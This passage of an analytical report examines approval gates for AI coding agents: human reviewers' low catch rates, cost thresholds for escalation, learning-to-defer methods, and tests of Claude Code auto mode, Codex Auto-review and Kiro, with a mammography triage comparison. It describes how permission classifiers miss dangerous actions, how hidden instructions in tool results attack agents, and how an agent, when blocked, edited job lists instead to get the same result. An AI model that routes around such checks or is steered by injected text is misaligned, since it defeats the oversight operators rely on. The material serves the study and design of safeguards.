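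The agent stated its position before the participant did on 77 per cent of the choices, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account in the German trade press. When participants had already taken the opposite position, they switched to the agent's 60 per cent of the time. KIberblick lists the study's limitations: it used only one task, with synthetic data; the participants knew the methods but not agriculture; and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. Without that instruction, the agent still picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

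Because neither option was wrong, the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. But it suggests that someone who has worked with an agent for an hour is not an independent check on its next action. A prompt that relies on the agent's own explanation may weaken that check further.

### Fewer prompts and clearer prompts

Sending fewer prompts may reduce reviewer fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or denied every action, and another saw only the actions that a language model escalated.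 A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| How the agent got permission | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model escalated some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model escalated all seven excessive actions, so it removed only unnecessary prompts. People still did not block more of the remaining actions. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw everything, but their decisions were also harder. With at most 18 prompts, the test was too short to show whether fewer prompts prevent the kind of decline that Anthropic saw after 50.

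The standing rules mostly postponed decisions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about excessive actions, they approved two thirds of them. The comparison with this group is less reliable, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to it. The excessive actions were also mild. Some people probably wanted the $12 travel insurance even though they hadn't asked for it, so approving it was not always a mistake.

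The evidence for better prompts is stronger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless until a reviewer knows their history. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

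Eighty volunteers each received one of four kinds of prompt. The shortest briefly described the action, and the next added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." A separate monitor supplied these facts without relying on the agent's account. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

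| Prompt | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, joined into a consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points over the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating it made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where both groups approved seven of 30 harmful requests. The approach also needs a monitor to detect the problem, and the one Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations.

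Even for the short prompt, these catch rates are far higher than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Half of the requests here were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session. Wolfe's result suggests that this rarity alone would make people miss a larger share, although the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and dangers. The 75.8 per cent catch rate is therefore probably too high to expect with an agent that rarely does anything harmful.

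Human reviewers can improve an agent's performance as well as catch dangerous actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents performed better when a person could review and steer their work than when they worked alone. In a 48-participant experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming steps along the way cut the time to finish a task by 13.54 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Catching a mistake early can save more time than the interruption takes, which is a reason to ask during long tasks even if reviewers are poor at spotting danger.

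### The cost rule with an imperfect reviewer

The cost rule compares the expected loss from running an action, *pH* (the probability of harm times its size), with the cost of a review, *c*. If the reviewer's catch rate is *d*, escalation also costs *p*(1 − *d*)*H*, for the harmful actions that the reviewer approves. Escalation is cheaper when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*dH*).

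With a $10,000 loss and a $2 review, a perfect reviewer gave a threshold of 0.0002. At *d* = 0.136, the threshold is 2 / (0.136 × 10,000), or about 0.0015. The gate should send fewer actions for review because each review prevents less harm.

An action that isn't worth escalating may still be worth blocking. If blocking a harmless action wastes $20 of work, as in the earlier example, blocking is cheaper than escalating when *p* exceeds (20 − *c*) / (20 + (1 − *d*)*H*). A poor reviewer therefore narrows the range of *p* in which escalation is the best choice, because it raises the lower limit and lowers the upper one.

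| Reviewer catch rate | Run when *p* is below | Escalate | Block when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0002 | In between | 0.9 |
| 75.8% | 0.0003 | In between | 0.007 |
| 13.6% | 0.0015 | In between | 0.0021 |
| 5% | 0.002 | Never | 0.002 |

With these costs, escalation is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 10 per cent of dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers caught slightly more than that on average, but less than 10 per cent after 50 prompts.

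For the invented agent that proposed 10,000 actions, the cheapest policy with a perfect reviewer was to escalate the riskiest 2,000, which cost $12,000. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the best number to escalate is the riskiest 500, and the total cost is about $231,000. Blocking those 500 outright and running the rest costs about $32,500, most of it from harm among the actions that run.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw the joined-up consequence also rejected 14.2 per cent of harmless requests. If each wrong rejection wastes $20, these rejections add an average of $2.83 to the cost of reviewing a harmless action, more than the $2 review itself. At a catch rate of 75.8 per cent, the escalation threshold then rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0006.

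The same accounting can be used to compare two prompts. The fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs 28 cents if a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. It also led people to reject 5.8 percentage points more of the harmless requests, at a cost of $1.17 per harmless request, but it raised the catch rate by 30.8 points. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the fullest prompt is worth its cost when an action's expected loss is above about $4.70. The expected loss from a deployment command would often be above that threshold, unlike that from a minor file edit.

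### Harm in the whole system

Total harm includes the dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, which a bound on the gate leaves out. If a share μ of proposed actions is harmful and the gate escalates a share *s* of those, the total harm rate is

μ × (1 − *s* × *d*).

Suppose 1 per cent of actions are harmful and the gate escalates 80 per cent of those. The marginal harm rate is then 0.2 per cent, so the gate would satisfy a risk budget of that size. But if reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of the harmful actions escalated to them, total harm falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.89 per cent. If they catch 75.8 per cent, it falls to 0.39 per cent. If the gate blocked the escalated actions instead of asking, total harm would be 0.2 per cent.

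A better risk score cannot make up for reviewers who miss most harmful actions. Even if the gate escalated every action, reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent of harmful actions would let through the other 86.4 per cent, and total harm would be 0.864 per cent. To bring the total below 0.1 per cent by escalation alone, an operator would need reviewers who catch more than 90 per cent of harmful actions.

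An operator who wants a bound on total harm therefore has to measure the catch rate, for instance by swapping the text of a few prompts, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewers reject 14 of 100 planted commands, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 22 per cent. The planted commands also have to be about as rare and as hard to recognise as real ones. Planting many would make reviewers more alert and inflate the estimate.

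### Reviewers as a queue

The cost of a review, *c*, is not fixed either, because reviewers can handle only so many requests. The median review took 33 seconds with the clearest prompt. At that rate, 500 reviews take about 4.6 hours and 2,000 take more than 18. The policy with the lowest cost for the invented agent with a perfect reviewer would need more than two full-time people for every 10,000 actions.

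Waiting times rise sharply well before a reviewer reaches full capacity. Someone who averages 33 seconds per review can handle about 108 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the standard formula for the average time from request to decision is 1 / (capacity − arrival rate). This gives about a minute when requests arrive at half of capacity, about five and a half minutes at 90 per cent, and about 55 minutes at 99 per cent.

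An agent that waits an hour for approval may miss a deadline, and the files it was about to change may have changed by then. The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the gate runs the action after a time limit, the catch rate for that action is zero. If the gate blocks the action, the protection remains but the work doesn't get done.

Each extra prompt can also make the reviewer less careful with the others. For the invented agent, the riskiest 100 actions include 20 harmful ones, and the next 400 include four. If reviewing only the riskiest 100 kept the catch rate at 17 per cent, reviewers would stop 3.4 harmful actions. If reviewing all 500 lowered the rate to 5 per cent, they would stop only 1.2, about a third as many, despite doing five times as many reviews.

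The cost of a prompt should therefore include its effect on the catch rate for other prompts. If one more prompt lowers that rate by 0.01 percentage points, and the other prompts contain 20 actions that would each do $10,000 of harm, the expected extra loss is 0.0001 × $200,000 = $20, ten times the direct cost of the review. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent over roughly 50 prompts was much steeper, about 0.24 points per prompt, though Anthropic's experiment does not establish how much of it the prompts caused.

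### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, as if people were equally good at every case. A branch of machine learning called learning to defer instead uses records of human decisions to learn which cases a person handles better than the model. The early formulations, by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, train the model and the deferral rule together so the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, if all errors are equally bad, the best rule hands over a case when the person is more likely than the model to get it right.

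Escalating commands that a model is unsure about makes the outcome worse if reviewers judge them less accurately than the model does. This would happen if the model were right about 70 per cent of a group of commands and reviewers were right about only 60 per cent. In Anthropic's counts, an extreme case, the testers did better than the classifier on six dangerous commands and worse on 800. A rule trained on those commands would hardly ever defer to reviewers. A real gate would also need records of harmless commands, where people may do better.

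These formulations place no limit on how many cases people receive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension by Alves and colleagues (2024) that uses advance estimates of experts' error rates to assign cases among several experts without exceeding each one's workload limit. If requests arrive in bursts, however, a rule can keep the average workload within its limit and still create a long queue.

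In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose a rule for sending posts to human reviewers that accounts for how many posts are already waiting. Their example is Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. For each type of post, their method estimates the loss from the best decision the model could make without human help. It sends a post to a reviewer only if that loss, multiplied by how long people would keep viewing the post and by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the method chooses a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

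The remaining loss depends on severity as well as uncertainty. Suppose wrongly removing a harmless post causes a loss of one unit. If one type of post is harmful half the time, and keeping a harmful one also causes a loss of one unit, the remaining loss is 0.5 whether the model keeps or removes the post. If another type is harmful one time in 20, but keeping a harmful one causes a loss of ten units, the remaining loss is also 0.5 if the model keeps the post. A rule that escalated only borderline probabilities would send the first type to a person but not the second.

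Lykouris and Weng measured each method by its average regret, the extra loss compared with a benchmark that has the same limited reviewing capacity. Relying only on the model or only on people can produce regret that grows in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. With their rule, regret grows with the square root of that time, so a fourfold increase in the time doubles the regret. They proved that no deterministic method can improve on that growth rate. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue.

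Saketos and colleagues studied a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. Each wrong answer has a cost, as does each review, and each waiting question adds a cost for every round it waits. The best rule is again a threshold, but it changes with the length of the queue. Their experiments set the cost of an error at 1, of a review at 0.25 and of a round of waiting at 0.03, with a 35 per cent chance in each round that the expert finishes a question. For the last question in a run, their formulas give these thresholds:

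| Questions already waiting | Ask the expert if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

With seven questions waiting, the model should answer even when it is probably wrong. That may be tolerable for a quiz question but not for an irreversible action. If the loss from an error were 10,000 instead of 1, the same queue would hardly change the threshold. A busy operator should therefore drop questions about minor mistakes first.

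The system in these experiments also had to learn how reliable the model's confidence was, and it saw the correct answer only for questions that the expert had finished. It therefore faced the missing-label problem with an added delay. If the first few reviews make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops asking and never gets the answers that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, so it asks more at the start and less as evidence accumulates.

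They tested their method on two sets of maths questions and one of medical exam questions, with two language models and 100,000 questions per run. A variant with less cautious estimates had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. On the medical questions, a method that treated the model's confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much regret. Even when all 20 sampled answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 per cent of the time and the smaller one 68 per cent.

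Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, assume that reviewers are always right and that a long queue makes them slower to respond but no less careful. If reviewers miss most dangerous actions, the benefit of each review is multiplied by the fraction they catch, and the threshold for asking has to rise even when the queue is empty. Their approvals are also unreliable labels, so learning to defer can account for a reviewer's weaknesses only if someone independently determines which actions were harmful.

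## What deployed coding agents show

Companies that sell coding agents can see how people respond to approval prompts during real work. They record what users approved, but rarely whether an approved action was dangerous. Most published figures also come from the companies that built the approval systems.

### How people answer permission prompts

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97 per cent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 per cent of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command), and users approved 97.1 per cent of those requests. That is 158 prompts and about five rejections per 1,000 tool calls.

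Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts switched off, as did 13.4 per cent of Kiro sessions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which lets the agent run any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did the same with Codex, the company's coding agent.

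An approval rate of 97 per cent fits careful and careless reviewers equally well, so it does not show that users approve without reading. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous action and nothing else will approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, while one who approves everything will approve 100 per cent. Codex's automatic reviewer, for example, approved 99.1 per cent of requests from real work at OpenAI, yet it rejected 90.3 per cent of the synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

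Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, and suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands. That may be true, but users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of inattention, because the vendor knew which prompts were dangerous.

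### Supervision by experienced users

Some users who stop approving each action still watch the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

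Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The comparison can't rule out that people who stay for 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the start, or that they give it harder tasks that need more correction. Few of the listed reasons for interrupting concern danger. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

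Interrupting also differs from escalation because the agent has already begun to act. It can stop a misguided rewrite before it takes an hour, but it can't restore a deleted database. Users have the most time to interrupt during the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

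Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in only 11 per cent it sought approval or confirmation. Most of these questions would not replace an approval gate, because an agent that misreads its permissions has no reason to ask about them.

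The study also covers 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's API, nearly half of them in software engineering. Claude classified the calls and judged that 73 per cent involved a person in some way and 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If the 0.8 per cent figure is right, a fixed tier that escalated only irreversible actions would stop an agent about once in 125 actions, compared with about once in six for Kiro's prompts.

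That comparison is rough because the two sets of agents do different work. Claude also judged each call in isolation, without access to the customer's other systems, and an action that looks reversible on its own, such as a push to a server, can still leak code. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the raw data.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model that acts as a classifier. Anthropic describes the following steps.

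1. Claude Code runs tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. It ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. It runs edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can review them later through version control.
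3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The filter answers yes or no in a single token, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block.
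6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, as it might persuade a person. It also removes the results of tool calls, where hostile instructions usually arrive. A separate program scans those results for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

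This protection also prevents the classifier from checking some of the agent's choices. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through a list and picks a job with a similar name. The classifier gets the name of the job but not the list, so it can't check whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to hostile text.

Fixed tiers still apply alongside the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, but some actions still need a person's approval, including recognised deletions of critical folders and any tool that the user has marked "ask". Customers also add their own rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, which develops driverless-vehicle technology, who forbid recursive deletes outright. A manager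 at the healthcare company Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

### What the March error rates mean

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work and found a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent. Auto mode let through about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a false negative rate of 17 per cent. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

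With only 52 cases, the false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent (the exact 95 per cent interval). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

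How many blocks are justified depends on how common dangerous actions are. The table applies Anthropic's two rates to 10,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are false alarms | Dangerous actions run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 32% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% | 0.2 |

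If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five in six blocks are false alarms. Uncertainty about the false negative rate hardly changes this share, but it means that anywhere from 0.8 to 3 dangerous actions could run.

After most false alarms, the agent only has to retry once. They would do more harm if the gate escalated every block, because users would learn that most prompts are pointless. Escalating after three blocks in a row filters out these errors well. If false alarms occurred at random, three consecutive actions would all trigger one about once in 16 million times, so a run of blocks probably means the agent keeps attempting something similar.

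About 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, 9.9 per cent of sessions with only 26 actions would include a block even if none of the actions was dangerous (1 − 0.996^26 = 9.9 per cent).

Anthropic's figures are measured error rates, not guaranteed bounds, and Anthropic did not calculate a threshold from a chosen risk budget. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases, but calibration data must be kept separate from tuning. Even if the 52 cases had been a random sample of future dangerous actions and had not been used for any tuning, the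 exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 would have certified only that the false negative rate is below about 28 per cent.

### AmPermBench

An outside test in April 2026 produced far worse numbers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target, scope or risk is not. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. It worked in isolated containers with simulated tools.

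One request, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", covers only the user's own job for that ticket, but the cluster also holds jobs with very similar names that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determined which targets each request allowed. Claude Opus then labelled every action that changed something, and a human annotator agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

| Actions | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, run | False negative rate | False positive rate |
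|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

Auto mode hardly improved the final results. The agent safely completed 32.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128, with one run of each.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the difference in workloads. Anthropic's cases are accidents from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places allowed and forbidden targets side by side. More than half of the actions in the test were unauthorised, which would be very unusual in daily use. They say the comparison does not show an error in Anthropic's measurement.

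This explanation fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. To distinguish two similar jobs, the classifier would need information about who owns each one, which is usually in the tool results it never receives. It seems to rely partly on signs of general danger instead. When requests concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, the classifier was stricter but not much better at distinguishing allowed targets from forbidden ones. The false negative rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, but the false positive rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent.

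File edits account for the rest of the gap. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files instead. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. These edits were most common in the task of removing stored files, where 92.9 per cent of unauthorised actions ran.

That figure probably overstates the danger, because the test used a list in the container in place of real cloud storage. In a real project, editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a cloud service. Without that task, the false negative rate is still 64 per cent (37 of 58), so the file edits do not explain most of the result. Some projects do keep live systems' settings in ordinary files, and there the gap in auto mode's coverage is real.

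AmPermBench tested one version of the gate with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it shows that a gate's false negative rate depends on the mix of actions the gate checks. An operator whose agents often act on shared jobs or branches can't assume that the 17 per cent rate will apply to them.

### Later tests

Anthropic has since changed the classifier to check where a push would go and to receive the state of a project's files before commands that could discard unsaved work. Both changes should help with errors of scope, but neither would identify who owns a job on a cluster.

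Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those that Anthropic used to make the improvements, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

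Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. It built 72 scenarios and tried each ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the gate had so few attacks left to stop, the test is weak evidence of how well it works, though it is good evidence that the agent as a whole resists such attacks.

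The Codex test showed more clearly what a gate can add. When Codex had full access, 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Automatic review reduced that to 5.83 per cent, a drop of about two thirds. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results appeared.

Researchers without ties to Anthropic have tested auto mode again, but not on AmPermBench's ambiguous requests. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode in October 2026, but they replaced Anthropic's classifier with an OpenAI model, so their result is weak evidence about the product as sold. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access agent defences leave open, recorded auto mode's verdicts inside Claude Code itself. Auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's message, but blocked some when the instruction was in the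 system prompt, the developer's background instructions. This fits a design that treats the user's words as consent. It also means a careless instruction from the user can remove much of the protection.

### Manual approval and auto mode in the field

All of these tests use chosen or invented dangers, but Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tried.

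These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or left unflagged in each mode.

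Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm than auto sessions even if people reviewed prompts perfectly. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode lets an agent work longer between interruptions and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

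The grading model could also have made different mistakes in the two modes. In manual sessions, for example, it had to decide whether a user who approved a prompt had explicitly asked for the action. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval, as the tester experiment suggests, but doesn't show how much safer. Anthropic could have learned more by making auto mode the default for a random half of accounts and counting serious incidents in both halves.

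### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI uses a sandbox to decide which actions need review. Inside it, Codex can read files, edit in permitted folders and run local commands without asking. It has to request approval to go outside the sandbox, for instance to use the network. In Auto-review, released in April 2026, a second agent answers the request instead of a person.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

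Codex's reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier, which works from a stripped record. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up without changing anything. These lookups could help with requests like those in AmPermBench, because the reviewer could check who owns a job. But the added information also exposes the reviewer to hostile text and the agent's own arguments. Trębacz and colleagues say that people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands.

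An agent whose action is denied must stop and ask unless it can continue by a substantially safer route. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

OpenAI measured the 99.1 per cent approval rate on requests that users had approved. It therefore counted those approvals as correct, although it is in doubt how often users catch dangerous actions. To test safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the overreach cases and 99.3 per cent of selected attacks by hidden instructions. The denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2 per cent when they included destructive deletions and tampering with data, though OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not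 serious.

These results do not show that Codex's gate is better than Claude Code's, which caught 83 per cent of its 52 real cases, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than mistakes from daily work. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that it would not stop a model from using a harmless-looking request for a harmful purpose or doing damage inside the sandbox.

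### Kiro's three-way verdict

Kiro's "Approve for me", launched in November 2026, is the only one of these three gates that can ask the user about a single doubtful action. Kiro applies the user's rules first. If no rule covers an action, a language model from Anthropic reviews it and can run it, block it or ask the user. If three steps in a row include a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user and gives the reason in the prompt.

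| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, edits in the project folder, narrow user rules | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions that the user's rules allow |
| Reviewer's verdicts | Run or block | Run or block | Run, block or ask |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | 3 steps in a row |
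| Published miss rate | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic overreach cases | None given |

During one week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70 per cent of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It sent about 2 per cent of the reviewed actions to the user and blocked under 1 per cent. The review interrupted users for about six actions in 1,000, compared with 158 in 1,000 in the earlier sample. The two samples may cover different people and tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Giri and Raina report how often the gate stopped actions but not how often its decisions were right.

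Kiro's three verdicts match the scheme that follows from Chow's rule, but Kiro asks the user when the reviewing model "isn't sure", with no published threshold or risk budget. Experiments have found that models often judge their own chances of success poorly. Ji and colleagues still suggest a similar approach for high-impact actions, because auto mode blocked about a third of the authorised high-impact actions in their test, and asking the user would let that work continue.

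The third verdict is useful only if users read these rarer prompts. In the earlier cost example, when reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, asking was the best choice only within a very narrow range of risk. Amazon could test whether users read the prompts by planting requests like those in Anthropic's tester experiment.

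## What deployed triage systems outside software show

Hospitals, a driverless taxi service and a statistical agency have all used software to help decide which cases need a person's attention, and their records show how thresholds work in practice. Companies that sell coding agents rarely learn whether an action a user approved was dangerous, whereas a breast-screening programme learns which of the women it sent home had cancer, though this can take two or three years.

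### MASAI: one reader or two

Outside the United States, two people usually read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's screening programme, tested whether software called Transpara could decide which examinations need a second reader. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

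Only the top score, 10, counted as high risk, so the threshold came from the vendor's scale and not from a limit on missed cancers. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* that 10.1 per cent of 117,709 examinations in a Norwegian sample had that score. If a tenth of examinations get two readers and the rest get one, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 per cent, compared with the 44 per cent the trial reported. A radiologist still read every examination, so the software never decided a case alone.

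*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

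| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The measured rate with AI support was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This result meets the target but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

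The 20 per cent margin works much like a risk budget. Unlike a conformal bound, it limits harm relative to existing practice. It also covers the whole system, including the radiologists' mistakes, which a bound on the gate leaves out.

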